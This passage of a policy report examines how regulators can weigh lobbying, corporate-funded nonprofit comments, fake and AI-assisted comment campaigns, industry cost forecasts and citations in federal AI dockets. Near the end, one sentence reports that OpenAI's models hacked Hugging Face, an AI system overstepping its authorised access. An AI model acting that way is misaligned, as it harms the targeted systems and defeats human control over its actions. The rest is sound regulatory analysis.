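### Covert and open subsidies

*Astroturf* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004), named after the term for artificial grassroots campaigns, models a firm that pays others to lobby. A regulator decides how strictly to treat a project whose harm is equally likely to be low or high. The firm wants leniency whatever the harm, so the regulator learns nothing about the harm from the firm's own lobbying. An interest group knows the harm and cares about it, but the regulator knows that the group leans towards leniency.

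Suppose the right strictness is 0 if the harm is low and 1 if it is high, and the group always wants one unit less than the regulator does. With quadratic losses, the group gains 3 from a policy of 0 instead of 1 when the harm is low, but only 1 when it is high. If a campaign costs 1.5, the group runs one only when the harm is low. This meets the separating condition for costly lobbying, so the regulator can infer the harm from whether the group lobbies.

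Now suppose the firm learns that the harm is high and secretly pays for half of the group's campaign. The group then lobbies whether the harm is high or low, and a regulator who expects this can do no better than a policy of 0.5. The subsidy costs the firm 0.75. If the firm's loss is twice the square of the policy's strictness, the milder policy saves it 1.5. The regulator's expected squared error rises from 0 to 0.25, the same as if nobody had lobbied. The regulator knows that some campaigns are secretly paid for but can't tell which, so the group's honest campaigns now win only half the leniency warranted.

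The regulator could investigate who paid for each campaign. In this example, it would have to check at least half of them to deter the firm from faking one. The share is this high because a regulator that trusts the campaigns it hasn't checked grants them full leniency, which makes a fake campaign more valuable to the firm.

Compulsory disclosure works better. If the firm has to report its payment, the regulator can infer from the payment that the harm is high, so the firm has no reason to pay. The group's campaigns become fully informative again, and the regulator saves the cost of the checks. Early drafts of the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 would have required companies to report this kind of spending, but those provisions never got out of committee.

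Disclosure doesn't help against what Lyon and Maxwell call the "bear hug", in which a firm openly pays a group before learning how harmful the project is. The deal commits the group to lobby in every case, or in none. The regulator knows about the payment but can no longer learn anything from whether the group lobbies, so it again chooses 0.5. The firm's losses in the example grow faster as policy gets stricter, so it prefers a guaranteed middle policy to a gamble between the extremes and would pay up to 0.5 for the deal.

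Such deals are more stable with a firm's critics than with its allies. If the harm turned out to be low, the firm and a friendly group would both want to cancel the deal so that the group could say the harm was low. The regulator can therefore lose more when a firm openly funds a critic than when it openly funds a friendly group.

### Corporate grants and nonprofit comments

Bertrand and colleagues looked for signs of hidden sponsorship in US rulemaking. They took the grants that large companies' foundations reported on their tax forms and matched the donors and recipients by name to 981,232 comments that organizations sent to federal agencies between 2003 and 2016. They then compared each company-nonprofit pair with itself over time.

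A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company in the year the company gave it a grant or the year after. The increase was only 0.13 percentage points, from an average of 0.175%, because most pairs of companies and nonprofits have nothing to do with each other. But there are a great many pairs, and for about 10% of the average company's comments, a nonprofit it had recently funded also commented on the same rule.

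The wording of the comments changed less. After a grant, the two comments were more similar than usual for that pair by 6% of a standard deviation, which is barely statistically significant. The evidence that grants affect whether nonprofits comment is therefore stronger than the evidence that grants affect what they write.

Agencies also paid more attention to companies whose grantees had commented. Their published discussion of the final rule was closer to such a company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that regularly name commenters cited these companies about a third more often. Bertrand and colleagues measured the agencies' discussion rather than the binding text, so the results don't show whether this attention changed the rules.

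Several innocent explanations don't fit the results:

- **Shared interests.** A drug company and a health charity may always care about the same rules, but comparing each pair with itself removes any lasting similarity.
- **A busy year.** The company or the nonprofit may simply have given, received or commented more that year. Allowing for this reduces the 76% increase to 46% but doesn't eliminate it.
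- **Opposite views in similar words.** A test of how negative the comments were found no sign that grantees systematically disagreed with their donors.
- **Direct lobbying.** The link to final rules stayed the same after accounting for what the company spent on lobbying the agency.

Grants made in the year after a comment had no clear link to joint commenting, which is evidence against rewards paid afterwards. The working-paper version, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2018), also considers "hush money", or grants that buy silence. Hush money should make nonprofits comment less in the areas where they usually comment, but the paper finds that the link between grants and joint comments is strongest in those areas. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody can observe the comments that nonprofits decided not to send.

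The remaining innocent explanation is that a company finds nonprofits that already agree with it on a particular rule and gives them money to say so. Bertrand and colleagues think this would require implausibly precise targeting, but they can't rule it out. Such grants would still mislead a regulator who didn't know about them. If ten nonprofits oppose a rule and ten support it, and a company pays eight of the opponents to write, the regulator receives eight sincere letters that make nonprofits seem more opposed to the rule than they are.

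In some cases, the evidence of paid advocacy is much stronger. Bertrand and colleagues describe how the utility Florida Power and Light gave $225,000 to the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. In 2014, the branch sent the state's utility regulator comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. The regulator cited the comments in a decision that cut energy-efficiency goals by 90%.

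A regulator shouldn't dismiss every nonprofit with a corporate donor. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3% of large companies' charitable giving may be politically motivated, so most grants probably have no bearing on what the recipient says. If commenters disclosed who funds them and when the money arrived, it would help the regulator tell politically motivated grants from the rest. But companies also give directly, without a foundation, and the tax records used in the paper don't include those gifts.

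### Mass campaigns at the EPA

A sponsor can also get thousands of people to send the same letter. Brookings' *More than spam?* found such campaigns on only 57 of 359 rules that the EPA proposed between 2007 and 2014, but some campaigns were very large. A 2014 proposal defining which waters federal law protects received more than a million comments, about 90% of them identical letters from organized campaigns.

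Advocacy groups ran three and a half times as many campaigns as industry did, and theirs were on average twice as large. In 57% of all campaigns, commenters asked the EPA to adopt the rule as proposed, and in 30% they asked for a stricter one. This support was so predictable that officials learned little from its direction, and its size mainly reflected how many members a group could mobilize.

Industry's campaigns were smaller but in some ways more informative. Few industry sponsors organized campaigns repeatedly, and 45% of industry campaigns addressed a specific part of the rule, compared with 25% of advocacy groups' campaigns. Industry campaigns were also less likely to name their sponsor, and a letter might identify its writer only as a poultry producer.

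These counts don't show whether the campaigns changed any rules. Brookings leaves the question open because nobody can know what the EPA would have done without the campaigns. But officials do use the numbers to defend decisions. In 2011, an EPA official told a House committee that more than 800,000 comments supported a clean air rule, and about two thirds of those had come from campaigns.

### Fabricated comments on net neutrality

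As far as anyone knows, the people who signed the EPA letters had agreed to send them. But New York's Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 2017 about net neutrality were fake. The FCC had proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, had spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*.

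The group wanted to make public support for repeal look widespread. According to Fortune (2021), internal documents described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". The campaign hired marketing firms to collect comments, but the firms made them up. Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and repayments, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, and did not find that they had broken New York law.

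Industry wasn't the only source of fake comments. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a single college student in California apparently sent about 7.7 million comments opposing the repeal. Only about four million comments, less than a fifth of the docket, were genuine. An official who compared the totals for and against would have learned mostly how many comments a marketing campaign and a student's software had produced.

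### AI and the cost of volume

Investigators caught the fake comments sent to the FCC because the fakes were relatively crude. In 2021, Farrell and Schneier warned in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that AI would let people produce genuine-seeming comments on a similar scale.

The best-documented case so far is in Southern California, where the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules to phase out gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* quotes the agency's spokesperson calling that number unusually high. The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns, according to a Los Angeles Times story carried by Government Technology.

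When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not sent the message and knew nothing about it. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, it was still unclear who had funded the campaign and how many people's names it had used without consent. The article also reports that CiviClick faces similar allegations over gas projects in North Carolina. In March, California lawmakers asked the state's Attorney General to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

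It is unclear how much of the text AI wrote, or how many senders were real people who had agreed to a template. Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. The comments may not have decided the vote, since board members also heard directly from the gas industry. Environmental groups also ran comment drives, including Earthjustice's *Tell SoCal regulators*.

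When comments are easy to produce, a large number of them is weaker evidence of public opposition, even if nobody commits fraud. If writing a letter takes an evening, 20,000 letters are good evidence that many people care. Suppose 30% of proposals face wide public opposition, and 90% of those draw 20,000 hostile letters. If campaigns are so expensive that only 5% of other proposals draw as many, the letters raise the estimated chance of wide opposition from 30% to 89%. If sponsors can afford to buy that many letters against 60% of the other proposals, the same letters raise it only to 39%, which makes it harder for people who really do oppose a rule to prove it.

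A sponsor also can't make up for this by sending more comments. In the earlier example, a company's campaign was credible only if it cost more than the $20 million the company would save by blocking a workable rule. Broadband for America paid about 49 cents per fake comment, so spending $20 million at that price would take about 40 million comments. If AI reduced the price to a tenth of a cent, it would take 20 billion, more than twice the number of people on Earth.

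A regulator can still check whether the senders exist by contacting a random sample of them, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of comments. If 10% of the comments are fake, a regulator that contacts 30 senders and gets an answer from each has a 96% chance of finding at least one fake. But a real person who confirms sending a letter may not know who paid for the campaign, so finding the sponsor requires disclosure or an investigation.

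## Industry cost predictions compared with what rules later cost

When companies warn that a rule will be ruinously expensive, a regulator can check how accurate earlier warnings were by comparing estimates of a rule's cost made before it took effect (ex ante) with estimates made afterwards (ex post). Researchers have done this mainly for pollution and workplace safety rules. But most of the forecasts they checked came from the agency that wrote the rule, so they are only indirect evidence on whether industry exaggerates.

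### Forecasts by regulators

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), compared forecasts with outcomes for 25 rules, 18 of them from the EPA or OSHA. They generally called a forecast accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it.

| What the agency forecast | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution reduction | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
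| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The paper's abstract gives six underestimates of total cost, but six is the number of underestimates of unit cost. The published version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covers 28 rules. Estimates of total cost were too high for 14 of them and too low for three.

Regulators therefore overestimated total cost much more often than they underestimated it. For unit cost, the EPA and OSHA erred equally often in each direction, with six forecasts too high and six too low. The results differ because total cost also depends on how much pollution a rule removes:

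$$\text{total cost} = \text{cost per ton removed} \times \text{tons removed}$$

Suppose an agency expects companies to remove 1,000 tons of pollution under a rule at $1,000 a ton, for a total of $1 million. If they remove only 500 tons at $1,200 a ton, they spend $600,000. The agency overestimated the total cost even though it underestimated the cost per ton.

Some rules cost less than expected partly because they achieve less. Before OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens, which steelmakers use to turn coal into fuel, OSHA's consultant expected three steel firms to spend about $91 million. They spent $5–7 million, largely because they did not fully comply. An opponent who had warned that OSHA was underestimating the cost of each unit of protection would have been right. With asbestos, the consultant had assumed that workers' exposure was much higher than it was, so there was less to clean up than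 expected.

Agency forecasts also depend on industry, since Harrington and colleagues note that most of the underlying data come from the regulated companies, directly or through consultants. Companies also have a strong reason to point out when an agency's estimate is far too low, but nobody has a similar reason to point out when it is far too high. Even if every correction is honest, the errors that remain after the comment period will tend to be overestimates.

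In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, Simpson (2011) argues that counting overestimates can't show that forecasters are biased. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing $50 million and a 20% chance of costing $300 million. The best forecast is the average, $100 million. Over many such rules, this forecast will be too high four times out of five, and the ratio of forecast to actual cost will average about 1.7. Yet total forecasts will match total costs, because the large underestimates on the few expensive rules offset the overestimates on the rest.

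Simpson compared forecast and actual total costs for 18 rules in four countries and found no statistically significant bias in the forecasts. The published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), warns that this is weak evidence of accuracy because the data are few and noisy. Individual forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later figure to 11 times that figure.

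More recent work has not settled whether cost forecasts tend to be too high or too low. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) reviewed 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. They could judge the EPA's forecast of total cost for only three rules. Two of those forecasts were probably too high and one was about right. Forecasts of unit cost were probably too high for four rules and too low for at least two, and they drew no general conclusion.

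The study did find that for 10 of the 13 rules, companies complied in ways the EPA had not expected. For a rule on emissions from car painting, the EPA expected most plants to install expensive equipment to capture the fumes, but carmakers mostly changed their paint. Several had been working on this with their suppliers before the EPA issued the rule, so they knew something about their future costs that would have improved the EPA's forecast.

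### Forecasts by industry

A few studies tested industry and EPA forecasts for the same rules. Simpson describes a 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, who checked forecasts of capital spending for five rules. Industry's forecasts were too high for four of the rules, and the EPA's were too high for three. Industry's overestimates were also somewhat larger, according to Harrington and colleagues. In 2002, Anderson and Sherwood compared forecasts for EPA vehicle and fuel rules with actual price changes. The EPA usually overestimated the price increase, but its forecasts tended to be closer than industry's.

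The most striking examples come from critics of industry. Goodstein and Hodges, writing in The American Prospect in 1997, listed a dozen cases in which the forecast was too high. In all but one, it was at least twice the actual cost. Many of those forecasts came from agencies or their consultants, including those for asbestos and coke ovens. *Cry Wolf*, a report by ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, concentrates on industry's own figures. It repeats some of Goodstein and Hodges's cases, so the two lists are not independent. The table below draws on both, and on Harrington and colleagues for the California cars.

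| Rule | Industry forecast | Later figure | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| California low-emission cars, per car | $788 | $83 | The forecast probably includes more kinds of cost |
| Limits on CFCs in car air conditioning, per car | $650–1,200 | $40–400 | The later figure is also an estimate |
| Catalytic converters in Europe, per car | £400–600 | £30–50 | The later figure covers only the part itself |
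| Low-sulphur fuel in Europe | €75–80 billion | Up to 55% less | The later figure is a revised forecast |
| Benzene controls in US chemical plants, per plant | $350,000 | Almost nothing | Nobody gives a measured cost |

California's regulator had forecast $114, much closer to the $83 it later found in its own survey. ChemSec's report includes a similar case from Germany, where the power plant association warned that limits on sulphur and nitrogen emissions would cost twice what the environment agency had estimated. The agency's figure turned out to be roughly right.

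The best-known case is weaker evidence of overestimated costs than critics suggest. Before the US started its market in sulphur dioxide permits, industry forecast a price of up to $1,500 a ton and the EPA forecast $750. By 1997, permits sold for about $100. But Harrington and colleagues cite an analysis in which the right comparison is between a forecast of $250 and a later price of about $125. The forecast of total cost for the programme's first phase was about right.

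Industry can misjudge a rule's scope as well as its unit cost. Britain's pesticide industry predicted that a European law would ban or restrict 15% of pesticides and reduce cereal yields by 20–30%. According to ChemSec, the British government accepted the estimate and cited it in official reports. The law led to almost no bans, and the number of approved pesticides rose from 250 in 2010 to 400 in 2014.

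Goodstein and Hodges also list cost forecasts that were far too low, all for cleaning up existing pollution. In 1972, the EPA estimated that the US needed $12.6 billion of sewage treatment systems, but spending by 1981 exceeded $160 billion. An industry warning that a rule will cost more than the agency expects is therefore sometimes correct.

### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. By early 1975, 13 workers exposed to it had died of a rare liver cancer. OSHA had proposed in 1974 that workers breathe no detectable amount of it, which in practice meant less than about one part per million (ppm).

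The industry said this was impossible. The Cry Wolf Project, another critic of industry, records two statements from 1974. In March, a working group of the Manufacturing Chemists' Association called any limit below 50 ppm "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". In July, a Hooker Chemical representative testified that the company's plants could not operate under the proposal and predicted at least 50,000 job losses. The president of Firestone's plastics division predicted "economic disaster" at 1 ppm.

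OSHA's consultant was also pessimistic. It considered 1 ppm unattainable and estimated that meeting looser limits, of 2–5 ppm in plants making the gas and 10–15 ppm in plants making PVC, would cost $109 million a year. OSHA still adopted a limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours. The industry sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the limit in January 1975 and rejected the claim that it was technically infeasible (ELR's *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA*, 1975). The judges said little about technical feasibility and concentrated on the danger to workers, according to ELR's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*.

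Companies met the limit. Researchers at the Wharton School later put the cost at about $20 million a year, less than a fifth of what the consultant had forecast for the looser limits. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, found that companies had spent $228–278 million in total, about a quarter of the $1 billion that another OSHA consultant had predicted for 1 ppm. PVC prices rose by about 6%.

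One important reason for the low cost was a new "stripping" process, which came onto the market within a year of the rule and let companies make PVC resin with much less exposure to the gas. Harrington and colleagues judge that the rule reduced exposure about as much as OSHA had expected, so non-compliance doesn't explain the low cost. OSHA didn't soften the rule much either. The final rule was slightly less strict than the proposal Hooker testified about, but the chemists' association had opposed any limit below 50 ppm, and its members went on to meet one 50 times stricter.

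The association's members may have believed their warning, since OSHA's own consultant made a similar mistake about 1 ppm. But even a more accurate warning would have done little to help OSHA choose a limit. An association that calls every limit below 50 ppm ruinous gives OSHA no basis for choosing between 25, 10 and 1 ppm.

### Honda's engine and other breaks in a common front

American carmakers made a similar claim in the early 1970s. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler told the EPA they could not meet the deadline and asked for a year's delay. Because all three said much the same thing, the EPA could learn little by comparing their statements.

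Honda, then a minor seller of cars in the United States, had developed an engine called the CVCC, which ignited a fuel-rich mixture in a small side chamber and used the flame to burn a much leaner mixture in the main cylinder. This produced less pollution, and in EPA tests in late 1972 the engine met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter. Honda then fitted its system to a full-sized Chevrolet Impala, and in 1973 the EPA found that this car met the limits too. The second result answered an objection the American companies could have raised, that Honda's own cars were tiny.

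Honda stood to gain from strict limits, so its claims alone would have been no more reliable than its rivals', but the EPA could test the cars itself. The tests disproved the claim that no engine could meet the limits, but they did not show whether the American companies could retool their factories in time. Those companies still got a one-year delay in April 1973, after a court told the EPA to reconsider its earlier refusal.

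According to ChemSec, carmakers in Europe in the 1990s at first joined oil companies in opposing low-sulphur fuel. They then questioned the oil companies' cost estimates, pointing to lower costs in Sweden and Finland, where stricter standards already applied. Carmakers had a motive to challenge the estimates, because cleaner fuel would let them build more efficient engines. In Britain, the main suppliers had said that meeting more than 10% of demand with low-sulphur diesel would be prohibitively expensive or impossible. By 1999, all the major oil producers there had announced that they would sell only low-sulphur diesel.

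A regulator facing a united industry can look for a company that would gain from the rule and ask it for evidence, but that company has a reason to understate the cost of compliance. Harrington and colleagues note that the chemical company DuPont held patents on several substitutes for CFCs and may have seen a phase-out as a chance to win customers. DuPont's support would have been better evidence that substitutes existed than that they were cheap.

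### Exaggeration, innovation and softened rules

A cost forecast that turns out too high may have been deliberately exaggerated, but an honest forecaster can also fail to foresee an invention. In 1986, no company had a commercial process for making the chemical that replaced CFCs in most new American car air conditioners after 1991. Chemical plants avoided the predicted cost of benzene controls by substituting other chemicals. Companies also have little reason to work out the cheapest way to comply with a rule that may never pass, so their engineers may quote the price of existing equipment.

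A cost forecast that proves several times too high is weak evidence of dishonesty, because agencies also make large overestimates, without industry's motive to exaggerate. In 2011, the EPA expected its limits on mercury from coal power plants to cost $9.6 billion a year. Legal Planet's *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs* reports later estimates of around $2 billion or less, including one from an industry group. Many plants complied without the expensive equipment in the EPA's model, and cheap natural gas replaced much of the coal power.

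Comparing two forecasts of the same rule's cost, made at about the same time, gives better evidence. If both forecasters overlooked the same invention, their estimates would be too high by about the same amount. In California, unforeseen innovation could explain why the cost was $83 rather than the $114 the regulator predicted, but it can't easily explain why industry's estimate was almost seven times the regulator's. Some of that gap is probably due to indirect costs in industry's estimate, and some may be due to caution. The rest is probably exaggeration, but nobody has measured how much.

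Sometimes legislators change the rule after the forecast. The Federation of German Industries commissioned a study that predicted REACH, the European Union's law on chemical safety, would eliminate up to 2.35 million jobs in Germany. ChemSec cites a 2012 evaluation that put registration costs at about 1% of companies' turnover. But ChemSec reports that legislators had exempted polymers and reduced the testing requirements for chemicals made in small amounts. The 2012 figure therefore applies to a milder law than the forecast did, and the industry's warnings may have contributed to the changes.

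Delay has a similar effect. Harrington and colleagues point out that protests can postpone a rule long enough for companies to find cheaper ways to comply, so the original warning may have been about right for the rule as first scheduled. Proposals dropped because of a warning never enter the record. If companies succeed more often in blocking the rules that really would be ruinous, the remaining rules make industry's predictions look less reliable than they are.

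### How much to discount an industry forecast

The record justifies discounting industry's forecasts, but it doesn't justify a general discount on the EPA's or OSHA's estimates of unit cost. How much to discount industry's forecasts is uncertain. The critics' cases suggest dividing them by anything from two to about ten, but the critics chose those cases because the forecasts had failed. In the 1980 comparison, industry's overestimates were only somewhat larger than the EPA's. Halving an unsupported industry figure is a defensible starting point, and a larger reduction needs evidence about the particular rule.

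Even if a discount is right on average, applying it to every forecast would misjudge individual companies. If one company reports double its true cost and another reports its cost honestly, halving both figures corrects the first but leaves the second at half the true cost. Audited accounts or a trial at one plant would let the regulator treat the two companies differently.

Often a regulator only needs to know whether a rule's true cost is above or below a certain level. Suppose a rule would bring benefits worth $300 million and industry says it would cost $500 million. The rule is worth adopting if the true cost is below $300 million, which would mean industry had overstated it by more than two thirds. Industry has done that often enough that its forecast is a poor reason to drop the rule. If the benefits were only $30 million, the rule would be worth adopting only if industry had overstated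 the cost almost 17-fold, and its record would not justify assuming that.

These figures come mostly from rules that companies could meet by changing equipment, fuel or chemicals. Complying with an AI bill may mostly mean staff time, testing and delayed releases, so predictions of its cost need not be discounted as much. The record on vinyl chloride and diesel is a reason to be especially skeptical of claims that compliance is impossible, but such claims can be right. When OSHA limited lead in workplace air in 1978, it assumed that smelters would adopt new technologies, most of which never arrived. Companies relied largely on respirators and hygiene instead, and in 1994 lead levels in their plants' air were still above the limit.

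## Comments and evidence in federal AI dockets

Few US rules on AI have been in force long enough for anyone to compare their costs with industry's predictions. But federal agencies have often asked for comments on AI, and the dockets record the evidence commenters offered. Tran and colleagues counted and classified the sources that commenters cited.

### How Tran and colleagues counted citations

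Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, for terms such as "large language model". From 208 results, they chose 40 dockets, across 10 agencies, that mentioned AI or a related term and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. These dockets drew 13,698 comments. They dropped 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, about 80% of them from individuals. They also removed form letters, supplementary attachments and files with little readable text, which left 2,664 comments.

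Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash then extracted the citations. To test it, the researchers marked 4,813 passages in 101 comments by hand. The model found 81–90% of them, depending on the type of passage, and 80–82% of what it extracted was correct. These errors would bias a comparison between groups only if the model did worse on some groups' comments than on others'.

Simple rules sorted most of the citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Claude Opus 5 looked up many of the rest, and the researchers found that 620 of the 623 they checked were correct. Classifying the commenters was harder. The tool that assigned industry codes to organizations was right for 84% of a test set, though an organization with the wrong code could still end up in the right broad group.

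The table shows how many citations their statistical model predicts for a comment of typical length. The last two columns compare each group's use of research and legal sources with that of businesses, for comments of equal length.

| Commenter | Citations | Research articles, relative to business | Legal sources, relative to business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
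| Trade associations | 6.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 | 1.2 |

At equal length, civil society comments had 2.3 times as many citations as business comments, university comments 2.4 times and trade association comments 1.7 times. The additional citations in university comments were mainly to research, while trade associations cited more law and government documents. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations. Three of the ratios in the table (1.1, 1.2 and 2.8) are not statistically distinguishable from 1.

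About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed. This share did not differ reliably between the groups. Of the 921 different preprints that commenters cited, 44% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. AI research moves quickly, so a regulator that ignored preprints would miss much of the recent evidence.

Citing one's own work was common everywhere. Of 779 commenters, 56% did so at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research and 39% of universities', although the business figure rests on only 117 citations. The paper's discussion says businesses refer to their own research most often, but in its results, self-citations made up 40% of the research universities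 cited and only 16% of the research businesses cited.

### What a citation count leaves out

Tran and colleagues doubt that comments alone are a means of information capture, because businesses did not supply more technical material than other commenters. But they compared comments of equal length, and information capture, as Wagner describes it, depends partly on length. In their model, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. A company could overwhelm an agency with 300-page comments and still appear to cite little for their length. The results show that business comments are not unusually dense with sources, which is weaker evidence against capture than it first appears.

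Citation counts are also a poor measure of information. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train would have counted as zero citations, because the company was reporting its own records. An engineer's estimate of how long an audit takes would also count as zero. A comment with 30 citations to the agency's own reports would count as 30, but might give the agency no new information. Tran and colleagues also excluded spreadsheets and every attachment after the first, where a company might put detailed cost data or a study it had paid for. Only 165 submissions had several attachments, so this probably affected few comments, but those may include some of the most useful ones.

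The researchers did not record whether a comment supported or opposed anything, which is the main gap for understanding blanket opposition. They borrow a distinction between "issue advocates", who narrow a policymaker's options, and "honest brokers", who widen them. They class civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source. But by that standard, a group that cited 50 varied sources to oppose every proposal would also be an honest broker.

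Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which options a comment endorses or what the cited websites contain. They also did not examine what each citation was for, and they can't tell whether any citation affected a regulator. Many of the dockets have not led to a rule, so there is often no outcome to study.

Other researchers could add each comment's position to this collection, as Fan and Yao did for EPA rules. Most commenters would still have too short a record to identify blanket opposition. The collection averages about 1.5 comments per commenter, and it would take 14 straight objections to rule out that a group accepts one proposal in five.

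### Interviews and news reports on capture

Much of industry's influence occurs outside dockets, so researchers have also interviewed insiders. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, when nobody was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said industry influences policy through agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and remedies officials consider. Most did not think industry had captured US policy, but many worried that its influence could lead to weak rules or none.

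One expert at a technical research organization called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it. If so, trade associations that oppose every rule may influence governments without informing them. A former congressional staffer described a more difficult case: a cryptocurrency exchange hired former senior officials to speak at a hearing, and they gave Congress both useful expertise and points that suited the company. Members who ignored them because the company had hired them would have missed the expertise.

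The interviews are better evidence of how influence might work than of how common it is. Wei and colleagues recruited experts partly through their own contacts and showed them a list of ways to influence policy before asking which mattered most. The counts therefore reflect what a small group of experts recognized on a list, at a time when there was little regulation to influence.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to exaggerating what a technology can do, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification for resisting rules was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). A speaker can make either complaint about any rule, so neither helps a regulator tell a good rule from a bad one. The researchers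 did not record whether the same speakers accepted other rules.

The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that came from their own discussion forum, but in 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. The two people who labeled each article initially chose the same set of mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They later settled their differences by discussion.

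The definition of capture is also very wide. It includes breaking existing laws and cases where a government adopts industry's view of an issue. If a company persuaded an official with good evidence, that official could therefore count as captured. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their results can't show whether regulators know less because of it.

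### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Many people who oppose an AI rule say there is not enough evidence for it. Casper and colleagues quote several versions of this argument. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to wait until they understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the chance of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there is no past data to calibrate an estimate. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in a 2024 article that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

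Casper and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules, such as bans on particular uses, limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. A lack of evidence about a risk may justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting rule, which would produce that evidence.

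They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are much harder to measure than others. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers because an opponent could use the documents in court. Without a duty to document risks, even a company's own files may contain less evidence than its engineers have.

The case for a high bar is strongest when a mistake would be hard to undo. Dickinson argues that early rules can lock in early designs, discourage experiments and protect large companies from new competitors. Updating rules is also slow and legally risky for agencies, so a rule based on a wrong guess may outlast the technology it was written for. These objections apply to process rules too. Casper and colleagues call the harm from some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, but the same paperwork may be much harder for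 a small company to manage than for Google.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a ban would cost $100 million and would prevent $400 million of harm if a suspected danger is real, which the regulator thinks is 20% likely. The expected benefit is $80 million, so the regulator should not adopt the ban. Now suppose a reporting rule has a probability *q* of settling whether the danger is real. If it is, the regulator can adopt the ban and gain $300 million, so the reporting rule is worth

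$$q \times 0.2 \times (400-100) = 60q \text{ million dollars}$$

The rule is worth $60 million if it is certain to settle the question. If it costs $5 million in total, it is worth adopting with a 10% chance of settling the question, but not with a 5% chance. If it costs $5 million a year and nobody can repeal it for 20 years, it is not worth adopting even if it is certain to settle the question.

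Casper and colleagues are right that regulators shouldn't need proof of a danger before adopting a reporting rule that imposes little burden, but regulators do need some reason to think the reports will be useful. California already had an incident-reporting law when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, but that law didn't cover the hack. An expiry date would address much of Dickinson's concern about rules that outlast their purpose, because legislators would have to decide whether the reports had been worth the burden.

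Someone who objects that the evidence is too weak can still inform regulators by saying what evidence would be enough. Casper and colleagues argue that the milestones in Bommasani's article are so vague that existing work arguably meets some of them already. They add that five of its 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. But the article also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though it did not specify the role of regulators. The two sides therefore disagree less about the need for more evidence than about whether to require companies to provide it.

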